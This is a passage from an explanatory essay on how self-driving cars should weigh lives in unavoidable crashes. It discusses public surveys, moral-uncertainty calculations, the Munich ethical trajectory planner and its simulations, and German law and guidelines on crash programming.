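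The car park example is exaggerated, because cars there move slowly and would hardly ever have to hit anyone. If dilemmas are as rare as most engineers expect, a rule against old people would raise their risk only slightly. But the objection applies even to a small increase, because all of the extra risk would fall on old people, who could reasonably feel that the state had ranked their lives lower.

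Jaques also objects that the design of the Moral Machine's scenarios leads participants towards particular answers. If the only visible difference between two people is that one is fit and the other is large, participants who must choose have little else to base their choice on. A car could not reliably tell a doctor from a criminal, and neither label shows how much good a person does. Thinking about policies also brings in options that the dilemmas leave out, such as guardrails, better crossings and clearer sightlines.

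*Of trolleys and self-driving cars* (Königs 2022) gives another reason to discount judgements about single crashes. In the trolley problem, most people object to pushing a heavy man into the tram's path, but not to dropping him there through a trapdoor. The trapdoor seems very unlikely to make a moral difference. If such intuitions respond to irrelevant details, intuitions about self-driving cars, including the millions collected by the Moral Machine, probably do as well.

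Königs would rely on more general judgements instead, for example that drivers should not shift their risks onto cyclists and pedestrians. Researchers can ask the public about those too. Bigman and Gray came close by asking how all cars should treat children and old people, rather than what one car should do in a particular street. But irrelevant details can also affect answers to general questions. Support for treating the two groups equally differed by 16 percentage points between the two wordings of Bigman and Gray's question.

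### Surveys as advice

The Moral Machine's researchers wrote that policymakers should at least know what the public thinks, even if they do not follow it. They never proposed letting a poll decide the weights. In a 2021 book that Paulo and colleagues quote, Bonnefon accepts that governments may trust well-informed specialists, but regrets that governments gave citizens no chance to state their preferences when the specialists disagreed.

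Used in this way, surveys can show a government that a rule it thinks harmless would outrage people or put them off buying safer cars. Researchers can also use them to test whether a principle is widely shared, which is why Brändle and Schmidt include them in the first step of their method. The finding that few people want cars to consider sex is good evidence that people with very different moral views would accept a ban on doing so.

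This defence avoids most of the objections, because a government that treats preferences as advice can ignore the discriminatory ones and explain why. But it also means that the weights no longer come directly from the public. Someone must still decide how much the advice counts, and people who disagree with the result will complain to whoever makes that decision.

Treating public preferences as advice fits the voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues less well. They describe their approach as a foundation to which designers could later add ethical and legal principles, and as a source of preliminary guidance for ethicists. But when a car runs the system and no law covers the case, the system chooses the victim based on the voters' modelled preferences, and nobody reviews the advice first.

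### Would people agree if they talked it over?

A citizens' assembly could provide more considered public opinion than snap judgements. Organisers choose members by lot to resemble the population, and the members hear evidence, question experts and argue with each other before making recommendations. An assembly on crash algorithms could learn how patients recover from severe injuries and which manoeuvres each set of weights would lead to. It could also consider rules for all cars, as Jaques and Königs recommend, and publish its reasons for the minority to read. This would answer much of Harris's complaint about uninformed clicking.

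*All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on whether discussion would produce agreement. It draws on interviews with 46 experts, most of whom had worked directly on developing self-driving cars. The interviewers asked about two cases. In one, a car must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the car, which can either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. After each answer, the interviewers changed details, such as adding more people or putting one pedestrian on the wrong side of the road, to see whether the expert would reconsider.

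Thirteen experts kept their opinions in both cases, eight changed both and eight changed one. Eleven wavered without settling on a new view, and the other six avoided the question. The reasons they gave also differed:

- Seventeen appealed to saving more lives, though some of them had practical motives, such as that a single person's movements are easier to predict than a group's.
- Ten thought it very important that cars or pedestrians obey the rules of the road.
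- Eight refused to endanger the pedestrian on the pavement whatever the details, because the occupant had chosen to take the risk of travelling by car.
- Five would consider a victim's character or value to society.
- Three would protect the occupant no matter how many pedestrians died.

Even experts on the technology who had time to reflect did not converge on one set of values. Milford and colleagues did not ask everyone the same follow-up questions, so their counts cannot show which principle matters most to experts in general. The experts also talked to an interviewer rather than to each other, and nobody asked them to reach a joint decision. People who have to agree may be more willing to compromise.

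An assembly that still disagreed after hearing all the evidence would need a way to combine its members' views. Suppose its five members think a severe injury should count for 0.25, 0.27, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60 of a death. If the assembly adopts the median, the weight is 0.30, and a car that must either kill one person or severely injure three will injure the three. If it adopts the average, the weight is 0.364, and the car will kill the one. The members could choose the method themselves, and they would have good reason to do so before they knew which weight each method would give.

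## Does combining several principles or theories remove the problem?

An assembly that adopts one weight for a severe injury disappoints the members who wanted another. A designer might hope to avoid this by building several moral views into the software and letting each influence every decision. Philosophers have suggested doing this with probabilities. Engineers have built trajectory planners that add up several ethical principles or several people's points of view.

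### Giving each theory a probability

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is correct, as distinct from uncertainty about the facts. In "Autonomous Vehicles and Moral Uncertainty" (2017), Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim propose that programmers handle both kinds in much the same way. The programmer gives each theory a probability of being correct, and the car takes the manoeuvre with the highest expected moral value:

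$$EMV(a)=\sum_{j}P(T_j)\,V_j(a)$$

Here $P(T_j)$ is the probability that theory $T_j$ is correct, and $V_j(a)$ is how good manoeuvre $a$ is if that theory is correct. In "Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines" (2017), Kyle Bogosian argues that machines in general should be uncertain about morality, because people disagree too much to settle on one theory.

Suppose a car can stay in its lane, which will kill three people, or swerve, which will kill one bystander. The designer is 70% confident in harm minimisation and 30% confident in a theory that killing a bystander is far worse than failing to save someone. The values below are invented.

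| | Probability | Stay in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm minimisation | 0.7 | −3 | −1 |
| Theory that protects bystanders | 0.3 | −3 | −10 |
| Expected moral value | | −3.0 | −3.7 |

The car stays in its lane, even though the designer thinks that harm minimisation, which favours swerving, is probably correct. This can be sensible, because a designer who followed only the most likely theory would ignore a 30% chance of doing something terrible. Similarly, someone who thinks a dish has only a 10% chance of containing nuts shouldn't serve it to a guest with a nut allergy.

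The method also works well for some disputes about injuries. Suppose a car must either kill one person or severely injure three, and the designer cannot decide whether a severe injury counts for 0.266 or 0.338 of a death. If the designer gives each figure a probability of one half, the expected weight is 0.302. The three injuries then count for 0.906 of a death, so the car injures the three people. It would kill the one person only if the designer were more than 93% confident in the higher figure. People who disagree sharply about the probabilities can therefore still agree on the manoeuvre.

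However, an extreme view can change the result even at a low probability. If the designer assigns a 90% probability to the weight of 0.266 and 10% to the view that a severe injury is as bad as death, the expected weight rises to 0.339, and the car kills the one person.

### Theories have no common scale

Both injury weights measure harm in deaths, but whole moral theories usually have no common unit. The theory that protects bystanders may imply that killing one bystander is worse than letting three people die, and even how much worse, but it does not determine how large its numbers should be relative to a utilitarian's.

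Suppose the designer halves all of that theory's values, so that staying in the lane scores −1.5 and swerving scores −5. This changes neither the theory's ranking of the options, including risky ones, nor the designer's confidence in either theory. But the expected moral value of staying is now 0.7 × (−3) + 0.3 × (−1.5) = −2.55, and that of swerving is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−5) = −2.2, so the car swerves and kills the bystander.

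William MacAskill and other philosophers have proposed adjusting each theory's numbers so that every theory has the same variance, a measure of how far the values spread out. With only two options, this makes the gap between them the same size in both theories, so the more likely theory always determines the choice. The car would swerve, and the designer's 30% confidence in the other theory would make no difference. The method then loses much of its appeal, because a theory no longer has more influence when more is at stake according to it.

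Absolute prohibitions cause the opposite difficulty. If a theory forbids killing a bystander whatever the benefits, the natural way to express this is to give the act a value of minus infinity. Any probability above zero then rules out the swerve. A designer can use a large negative number instead, but the number chosen determines how many lives it takes to outweigh the prohibition.

### Whose probabilities?

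If the designer sets the probabilities, a Kantian can object to them just as she could object to the weights. She may be certain that it is wrong to kill a bystander, yet the designer programs the car with a 30% probability that her view is true, because that is the designer's own estimate.

A regulator could instead use experts' views. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, roughly a third of philosophers favoured consequentialism. A similar share favoured deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, and slightly more favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character. But the share of philosophers who hold a theory is not the probability that it is true, and a citizen might ask why philosophers should have this authority. Using the public's views instead would bring back the problems of surveys and majorities.

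Expected moral value is designed for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Citizens who disagree may each be sure of their own view, so an average of their views may not represent anyone's uncertainty. Averaging is better understood as a compromise, in which a minority sometimes gets its way on the questions that matter most to it. People with different outlooks might accept it because of this advantage over a formula based on one theory. They would still have to agree on the probability of each theory and on a common scale for comparing what the theories value.

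### Five principles in one planner

Three researchers in Munich, Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp, combine principles without asking how likely each is to be true. The planner they describe in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* works in four steps:

1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one poses to every road user.
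2. It sorts the paths by whether they are physically possible, whether they lead to a collision and whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best available category.
4. It follows the path with the lowest cost for a moment, then starts again.

To estimate the probability of a collision, the software uses a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The harm depends mainly on how abruptly the crash would change the person's velocity. The change equals the relative speed of the two road users multiplied by the other one's share of their combined mass. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 14 m/s hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's velocity changes by 13.3 m/s and the car's by only 0.7 m/s. The software then converts this change, $\Delta v$, into a harm $H$ between 0 and 1, which satisfies

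$$\ln\frac{H}{1-H}=k_0+k_1\,\Delta v+s$$

$H$ is the estimated probability that the crash causes an injury of MAIS 3 or worse. The constants $k_0$, $k_1$ and $s$ come from American crash records, and $s$ varies with the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. The researchers fitted the formula separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected road users such as pedestrians and cyclists.

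The planner combines four principles in its cost for risk. With the responsibility term in the form that Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives it, the formula is

$$J=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-\frac{w_B}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_iR_i$$

where $n$ is the number of road users and $R_i$ is the risk to road user $i$. The terms work as follows:

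- **Total risk.** $J_B$ is the sum of everyone's risk divided by $n$. This is the utilitarian part.
- **Equality.** $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between two road users.
- **Worst harm.** $J_M$ is the greatest harm that anybody might suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power $\gamma$ that brings it into line with the other terms.
- **Responsibility.** $r_i$ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that shows how far road user $i$ is responsible for the danger. It reduces how much that person's risk counts in the total.

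A pedestrian who steps out against a red light might have an $r_i$ of 0.5, which would halve the weight of the pedestrian's risk in the total-risk term. Drivers get a small $r_i$ even if they obey the rules, because their vehicles endanger others. The researchers leave the exact values to future work, so they still haven't settled how much fault should matter.

The effect of the responsibility term can also depend heavily on a mathematical detail. The formula printed in 2022 does not divide this term by $n$. With two road users and an $r_i$ of 0.6, the responsible person's risk would have a weight of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so this part of the formula would reward the car for putting that person in more danger. The researchers meant to rule this out, and Geisslinger's version of the formula does.

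The fifth principle, maximum acceptable risk, sets a limit. If any paths stay below it, the planner must choose one of them, weighing risk against comfort and progress. If none do, it considers only risk. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, a car without a limit overtook a slow scooter despite heavy oncoming traffic. With a limit of one in ten million, it stayed behind the scooter.

### Declining to rank death against injury

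The Munich researchers say they deliberately do not decide whether death or a life-long disabling injury is worse. But their planner gives both the same score, which is itself a decision to treat them as equally bad. On this scale, a broken thigh bone that heals, permanent paralysis and death each count as one injury of MAIS 3 or worse.

For a single victim, the choice may matter little, because a faster impact raises the chances of both serious injury and death. It matters when the car has to compare different numbers of victims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one manoeuvre is certain to hit one pedestrian at high speed, with a 90% chance of an injury of MAIS 3 or worse, including a 60% chance of death. The other is certain to hit two pedestrians more slowly, each with a 50% chance of such an injury, including a 10% chance of death. On the planner's scale, the first manoeuvre causes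 a harm of 0.9 and the second a harm of 1.0. A car that minimises total risk therefore takes the first, although this raises expected deaths from 0.2 to 0.6.

Someone who thinks severe disability can be as bad as death might accept this. Most people would probably want the car to hit the two pedestrians more slowly. The researchers wanted to avoid a controversial ranking and are open about the scale they used, but any single number for harm would have decided the question.

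The planner also has no term for how many people a vehicle carries. It counts each vehicle as one road user, so Lin's school bus with 28 children would have no more weight than a small car with only a driver. Better sensors might help count passengers, but someone would first have to decide that the number of passengers should affect a vehicle's weight in the algorithm.

### Total risk against equality

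The weights on the principles matter just as much as the harm scale. Suppose one path gives two people risks of 0.01 and 0.09, and another gives each of them a risk of 0.06. Leaving out the other terms, the costs are:

| | First path: 0.01 and 0.09 | Second path: 0.06 and 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk, divided by two | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Difference in risk | 0.08 | 0 |
| Cost if only total risk counts | 0.05 | 0.06 |
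| Cost if both terms have a weight of 1 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

A planner that considers only total risk takes the first path. A planner that gives total risk and equality the same weight takes the second, which has more total risk but shares it evenly. If total risk has a weight of 1 and equality a weight of $\lambda$, the two paths tie when 0.05 + 0.08$\lambda$ = 0.06, so the planner switches to the second path once $\lambda$ exceeds one eighth. A utilitarian and an egalitarian who both approve of including both principles can still disagree about whether $\lambda$ should be above or below one eighth.

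Equal weights can also make the planner endanger one person for nobody's benefit, which hardly anyone would defend. Suppose the planner could leave two people with risks of 0.02 and 0.06, or raise the first person's risk to 0.05 without helping the second. The weighted sum of total risk and inequality is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 if it leaves the risks alone and 0.055 + 0.01 = 0.065 if it raises the first person's risk. The planner chooses the lower sum, so it raises the risk. With only these two terms, this can happen whenever the equality weight is more than half the total-risk weight.

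People with very different moral views could agree to exclude weights above one half. That would be progress, and it is possible only because the formula is public. But reasonable people may still disagree about the remaining weights, which include values both above and below one eighth.

### What the simulations found

The Munich researchers tested their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They gave all the principles equal weights as an example. They also left out responsibility, because the other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. For comparison, they ran a selfish planner that minimised only the risk to its own car and a standard planner that ignored risk.

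Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone. Compared with the selfish planner, the planner that combined principles left the car's own risk about the same and substantially reduced the highest risks to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists. This is good evidence that a car can often protect other people without adding much risk for its occupants. It does not show that equal weights are right, and the researchers did not claim that it did. They left the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a "social consensus agreed upon by all road users".

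Geisslinger later ran 2,000 scenarios for each principle and for a combination of them weighted using a survey. The figures below are the total estimated harm across all the simulated crashes, so a total of 15 corresponds to about 15 injuries of MAIS 3 or worse.

| Planner | The car itself | Other road users | Pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable users only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
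| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combined principles | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ignores risk | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The combined planner and the planner that considered only total risk both did much better than the selfish planner for vulnerable road users. They differ from each other by 0.31 in total harm and by 0.08 in harm to vulnerable users, which is too little to show that either is better. Although the worst-harm principle is supposed to protect whoever could suffer most, on its own it caused more than three times as much harm to vulnerable users as the planner that minimised total risk. This is probably partly because the principle ignores probabilities, so a planner using it will choose a high chance of a serious injury over a tiny chance of a slightly worse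 one.

Tightening the limit on acceptable risk did not always reduce harm. With the combined principles, a limit of one in 100,000 reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but a limit of one in a million reduced it only to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the difference to the simulation, where other vehicles do not react and may run into a car that slows down. Real drivers would usually brake, so these figures are a poor guide to the best limit for real roads.

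### Weights from 247 people

Geisslinger's survey used an idea of fairness from Rawls. Participants chose between two ways of distributing risk between two unnamed people, neither of whom was the participant. In one question, the first option gave person 1 an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and left person 2 safe. The second gave person 1 a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and person 2 a 20% chance of the greatest possible harm. After nine such questions, software fitted weights for total risk, equality and worst harm to the participant's answers.

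On average, the 247 participants gave total risk a weight of 53.5%, worst harm 34.7% and equality 11.7%. The equality weight is about 0.22 times the total-risk weight. That is more than one eighth, so a car using only these two terms would choose the path with equal risks of 0.06. It is also less than one half, so the car would not endanger someone just to make risks more equal.

These averages hide wide disagreement, especially about worst harm. Most participants were German, and 80% were men. Geisslinger acknowledges that the average is a compromise rather than a consensus, and suggests asking people in future whether they could accept a given set of weights, even if it was not their first choice. That is much closer to Rawls's idea of justification than averaging preferences is. A set of weights that nearly everyone could accept would answer much of the charge of dogmatism, but nobody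 has yet shown that one exists.

The problem of scales also affects the survey weights. In the question above, the greatest possible harm is 0.6 under one option and 1.0 under the other, a difference of 0.4 in the survey. The planner, however, raises the greatest harm to the power $\gamma$ before applying the weight. If $\gamma$ were 3, the difference would be 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784, so the greatest harm would have almost twice as much influence on this choice as the participant's answers implied.

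### The published criticism

Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo criticised the Munich planner in "Taking Ethics Seriously in AV Trajectory Planning Algorithms", a 2023 comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which had also published the planner. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) summarises their complaint as a lack of transparency about how the Munich researchers chose the principles, how the planner resolves conflicts between them, and how its decisions fit the law and society's expectations. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Kirchmair and Paulo also objected that the researchers had taken some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other.

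The principles can conflict, as the choice between minimizing total risk and equalizing it shows. A weighted sum settles every such conflict automatically and leaves no sign that there was one. The charge that the principles are taken out of context seems fair, at least for the worst-harm principle. Rawls defended maximin as a way to choose the basic structure of a society. Leben's version for cars compares people's chances of survival, whereas the Munich version leaves out probabilities.

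The researchers have a good defence on transparency because they published their formulas and code. Anyone can check what a given set of weights would do, which is impossible with most commercial software. Their reasons for choosing these principles are more open to dispute. Geisslinger defends the choice in a dissertation submitted later in 2023, though not as a reply to the comment, arguing that any principle used alone gives an unattractive answer in some cases, so a planner needs several. Geisslinger rejects egoism and altruism because they depend on knowing who is in the car, and random choice because it would sometimes pick a path that the planner rates as worse.

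Geisslinger also points out that the three principles in the survey could explain all nine answers for 80.6% of the participants, compared with about 7% for random answers. This suggests that the principles capture much of what people care about. But the survey did not mention fault, promises or who was on the pavement, so it could not show whether a principle about those things was missing.

Paulo and Kirchmair have since looked for ways to take account of both public morality and traditional moral theory in their book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. Hölzer (2025), reviewing it in *Enter Technico*, finds the approach persuasive but thinks its recommendations may be too vague for engineers to implement. Anyone who makes them precise will have to decide what happens when public morality and moral theory conflict.

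### Ranking people's claims

Katherine Evans and colleagues propose an ethical valence theory in "Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles" (2020). Under this theory, each road user has a moral claim on how the car behaves. A claim's valence is its strength compared with other people's claims, and a "moral profile" sets how the car balances those claims against its passengers' safety. Under one profile, the car protects the person outside with the strongest claim unless this would put its passengers in severe danger.

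In the tunnel case, the car's choice depends on what "severe" means. Suppose the child has the strongest claim. On the invented figures used earlier, swerving part-way gives the occupant a 15% chance of dying, and swerving fully gives a 50% chance. If the profile allows the occupant a risk of at most 10%, the car stays in its lane and most likely kills the child. With a limit of 20%, it swerves part-way, and with a limit of 60%, it swerves fully. The limit has the same effect as the weight on the occupant's life in a harm-minimising formula.

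Evans and colleagues do not say which profile is right. They want a method that can represent several moral positions, so that people can judge whether the resulting behaviour is socially acceptable. The theory is useful for this because a claim may be easier to discuss than a coefficient. A cyclist, for example, can understand and object to the statement that passengers' claims come first. But a regulator who approves a car must still approve a particular ranking and limit.

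### A policymaker, a driver and a cyclist

Suryana and colleagues score possible paths by how well they match the reasons of different people. In their simulation, a car follows a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road whose markings forbid overtaking. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to avoid delay, and the cyclist wants enough space and does not want a car close behind for long. The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind.

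Each person gives every path a score between 0 and 1, and the software adds up the scores using a weight for each person. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. With more weight on the cyclist, a wide overtake scored highest, and with more weight on the policymaker, the car stayed behind. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change which path was chosen. Suryana and colleagues conclude that no path is best under all weights, and they do not recommend any set of weights.

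Equal weights are not neutral here, because the scoring formulas already contain a scale of values. Each score falls exponentially once a limit is passed, at a rate set by the same constant, 0.2. At any given moment, a score therefore drops by about 18% when the car is one metre over the centre line (the policymaker's score), one second beyond the driver's patience (the driver's), or one metre inside the cyclist's safe distance (the cyclist's). A metre of the cyclist's safety margin thus counts about as much as a second of the driver's time.

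The totals also depend on whose views the designer includes. A policymaker who does not risk injury on this road has the same weight as the cyclist who does. If the designer added a pedestrian or an oncoming driver, the totals would change even if nobody already included changed their mind.

To stop a designer from ignoring anyone, Suryana and colleagues multiply each path's total score by a "balance function", which equals 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when anyone has no weight. This discourages lopsided weights by lowering the score, but it multiplies every path's score by the same factor, so for any weights above zero it cannot change which path the car chooses. A designer could give the cyclist a weight of 1%, and the car would drive exactly as it would without the function.

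The framework is more promising as a tool for inspection. A regulator could use it to work backwards from the path a car chose to the weights that would have made that path best, without seeing the manufacturer's code. The regulator could then ask why, for example, the car seems to give so little weight to a cyclist.

### Whose risk does the car reduce?

The planner in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* combines risk as seen from different positions on the road. For example, the danger to a driver the car is overtaking depends partly on how well that driver can predict what the car will do. In one merging scenario, the car accelerated into a narrow gap under the assumption that other road users could predict its movements well, but slowed down and merged further back under the assumption that they could not.

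Leon Tolksdorf and colleagues, who designed the planner, call the equal-weight average of the car's own risk and other people's "collective risk". It was lowest, or tied for lowest, when the planner minimised it, as one would expect when the same quantity is used to judge the results.

The altruistic setting, which considers only other people's risk, exposed the car to much more risk than the collective setting did, without consistently making others much safer. People who care greatly about pedestrians and people who care greatly about passengers might therefore both reject it. Simulations can help public debate by showing that some options add a lot of risk for little benefit.

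The simulations cannot show that one half is the right weight for the car's own risk. Tolksdorf and colleagues tested only weights of zero, one half and one. Someone who thinks passengers should accept more danger because they chose to travel by car might prefer a weight of 0.3. If that weight made others a little safer and the car a little less safe, more simulations would measure both changes, but someone would still have to judge whether the trade was worth making.

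### Detecting conflicts instead of averaging them

All these planners reduce a disagreement to one total. Conflict-sensitive design instead makes the software detect when values conflict. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) sets a minimum for each person's score. If the policymaker's, driver's or cyclist's score falls below its minimum, the car looks for a different path, and the scores show whose reasons prompted the change.

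Setting a minimum for each person protects people better than a weighted sum in one respect. A weighted sum can let time saved for the driver make up for passing dangerously close to the cyclist, but no amount of saved time can justify going below the cyclist's minimum. Someone still has to set the minimums, and a high one for the cyclist may leave the car stuck behind the bicycle for miles. If no path meets everyone's minimum, the designer must also decide whose minimum to breach.

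A car in an emergency has no time to refer a conflict between principles to anybody, but engineers can look for such conflicts before it goes on the road. Geisslinger compared the paths a car would take under principles based on total risk, equality and worst harm. In most scenarios the difference was hard to notice, but in some the positions chosen for two seconds ahead were more than ten metres apart on average. A regulator could ask manufacturers to find such cases and publish what their cars do in each. The public could then concentrate on those cases, and a cyclist could see which principle determined how a car passed her.

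## What do laws and official guidelines say about who decides?

To judge how a car resolves such conflicts, a regulator needs the power to demand an explanation and a standard to judge it by. Germany was the first country to put rules for unavoidable crashes into its traffic law, and the European Union followed with similar ones. These rules forbid some weights and fix a few others, but leave most, including those for injuries, to manufacturers.

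### The German commission

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed a commission of fourteen people, led by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its report, the Federal Ministry of Transport and Digital Infrastructure's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains twenty rules. Three of them deal directly with dilemmas:

- Rule 7 requires cars to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person.
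- Rule 8 holds that a choice between one life and another depends on the particular situation, so nobody can program it in a way that is beyond ethical question.
- Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, but allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

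That August, the German government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

The commission knew that even Rule 7 could lead a car to harm people. Hitting a road tanker counts as damage to property, but the oil spill might hurt people, and so might a crash that cut off a city's power. The commission adopted the rule anyway because engineers can implement it and it should work in most cases.

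The commission also worried about paternalism, for much the same reason as Millar. It imagined a car on a hillside road that detects children playing ahead. A human driver could go over the cliff or risk killing the children. If a programmer chooses in advance, the decision is still someone else's, even if it is correct. The commission saw a danger that the state would prescribe the "correct" ethics to everyone.

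The commission held that nobody may oblige a car's user to die for others, but it did not conclude that passengers should choose. It also held that people involved in the risks of traffic must not sacrifice the uninvolved. To apply these principles to the hillside case, someone must first decide whether children playing on a road count as involved.

### Fewer victims, but no offsetting

Rule 9 seems to both permit and forbid programming a car to hit one person instead of three. Doing so reduces the number of victims, but it also appears to offset one life against three. German law helps explain why the commission wanted both parts of the rule.

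German criminal law distinguishes between acts that are justified and acts that are excused. Someone who smashes a shop window to rescue a child from a fire is justified, and so acts lawfully, because the child's life far outweighs the window. The prevailing doctrine does not allow lives to be weighed against each other in this way. Killing one person to save five is therefore unlawful, although a court may excuse the killer if it would be unfair to blame them for acting as they did under pressure.

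Lawyers have considered cases very like the trolley problem. In 1915 Josef Kohler imagined a driver who cannot stop and can only choose whom to hit. In 1951 Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car away from a full passenger train and onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel thought the official was not culpable.

Rule 8 relies on the same distinction. A court judges a driver afterwards and can consider the special circumstances, but a programmer must write a general rule beforehand. Kirchmair, in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, adds that Kohler and Welzel asked whether to punish an individual. Their answers don't determine which rule a legislature should adopt for every car.

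The constitutional obstacle in Germany is human dignity, which Article 1 of the constitution declares inviolable. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground. The court held that shooting down the plane would treat the innocent passengers merely as a means of saving others.

The commission thought crash software could be different, because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. If a program lowers the risk to every road user "in equal measure", then until the crash it was also in the interest of the people who became victims. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone although it will harm a few people nobody can identify beforehand.

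That condition is hard to meet. Suppose that in a country of ten million people there are 30 crashes a year in which a car can hit either three people walking together or one person walking alone. If everyone is equally likely to be in any of the four positions, a rule to hit the one instead of the three lowers each person's yearly risk of being hit from nine in a million to three in a million. But if half the population always walks in threes and the other half always walks alone, the rule lowers the first group's risk from 18 in a million to zero and raises the second group's from zero to six in a million. Self-driving cars might still make the lone walkers safer overall by preventing other crashes.

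The argument would also have saved the law on hijacked planes. Parliament passed it before anyone knew who would be on board, and it might have lowered every citizen's risk of dying in an attack. Kirchmair answers that shooting down a plane deliberately kills the passengers, while a car usually compares chances of avoiding harm. This is a real difference, but it shrinks as the car's predictions improve.

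The commission itself held that killing or seriously injuring someone is always wrong and that nobody may sacrifice one person to save several, so it did not draw the utilitarian conclusion. But it suggested that a car might have to choose the fewest deaths if several people were already in immediate danger. This would cover Kohler's driver, who will hit someone whatever he does, but not a car that swerves onto a pavement. The members could not agree on such cases and recommended further study.

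They did try to reassure manufacturers by drawing a comparison with airbags. A death caused by a faulty airbag remains a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonably expected of it to make the airbag safe. The comparison works well for a car that misjudges its braking distance, but less well for one that hits the person its programmers intended it to hit in such a case.

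### What the German Act fixes

The Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 began as the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), a bill from the federal government that parliament passed almost unchanged. It requires driverless cars to have an accident-avoidance system that

- aims to avoid and reduce harm;
- takes account of the importance of different legal interests when it cannot avoid harming one of them, with human life as the highest priority; and
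- uses no further weighting by personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another.

The Act leaves out the most disputed part of Rule 9. As Kirchmair points out, it contains no general ban on offsetting one life against another and does not require cars to protect the larger group. The government's explanatory memorandum adds that any rule on dilemmas must respect human dignity and the right to life, so a court could still interpret the Act as banning offsetting.

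The priority for life seems to settle one of the hardest choices in the earlier examples, where a car must either kill one person or severely injure three. The German constitution protects life and bodily integrity as separate interests. If life ranks higher, the car should injure the three. A manufacturer could not then use the weight of 0.338 for a severe injury, because it would lead the car to kill the one.

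But this only works when the outcomes are certain. Suppose one manoeuvre has a 1% chance of killing someone and the other is certain to injure three people severely. If any risk to life outranks any injury, the car must injure the three, which hardly anyone would want. If it doesn't, someone must decide how much risk of death is acceptable to prevent the injuries, because the Act doesn't give a number. A manufacturer that weights each injury at 0.266 of a death would accept a risk of up to about 80%, while one that uses 0.1 would accept up to 30%.

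The ban on personal characteristics is clearer, but its scope is also partly uncertain. The memorandum gives age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples. A car could give everyone's life the same weight and still estimate that a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die in a given crash as a 20-year-old. If it steered towards the younger driver for that reason, its choice would depend on age. Courts would have to decide whether this counts as weighting by a personal characteristic.

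The German federal government kept the provisions general. It argued that any attempt to judge particular dilemmas in advance would leave gaps, so the law should set only a framework for "programming parameters". The manufacturer chooses the parameters within that framework. It must carry out a risk assessment, show the authorities how it did so, and formally declare that the car meets the Act's requirements. In the memorandum, the government accepted that some technical requirements could not yet be checked, and that the manufacturer's declaration would be enough for those during a transitional period.

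### The ministry's numbers

The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022) is the German transport ministry's ordinance on approving driverless cars, last amended in May 2026. It requires a car to detect the people, animals and objects around it, weigh the risks to all the legal interests affected, and brake or swerve accordingly. So German law requires a calculation similar to a trajectory planner's, but doesn't specify the weights.

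The ordinance does limit how much weight the car can give its own occupants. If the car can save them only by endangering the lives of people outside, it must not give protecting those people a lower priority than protecting the occupants. Kirchmair calls this the "Mercedes rule" because it was a response to a Mercedes representative who had announced that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first.

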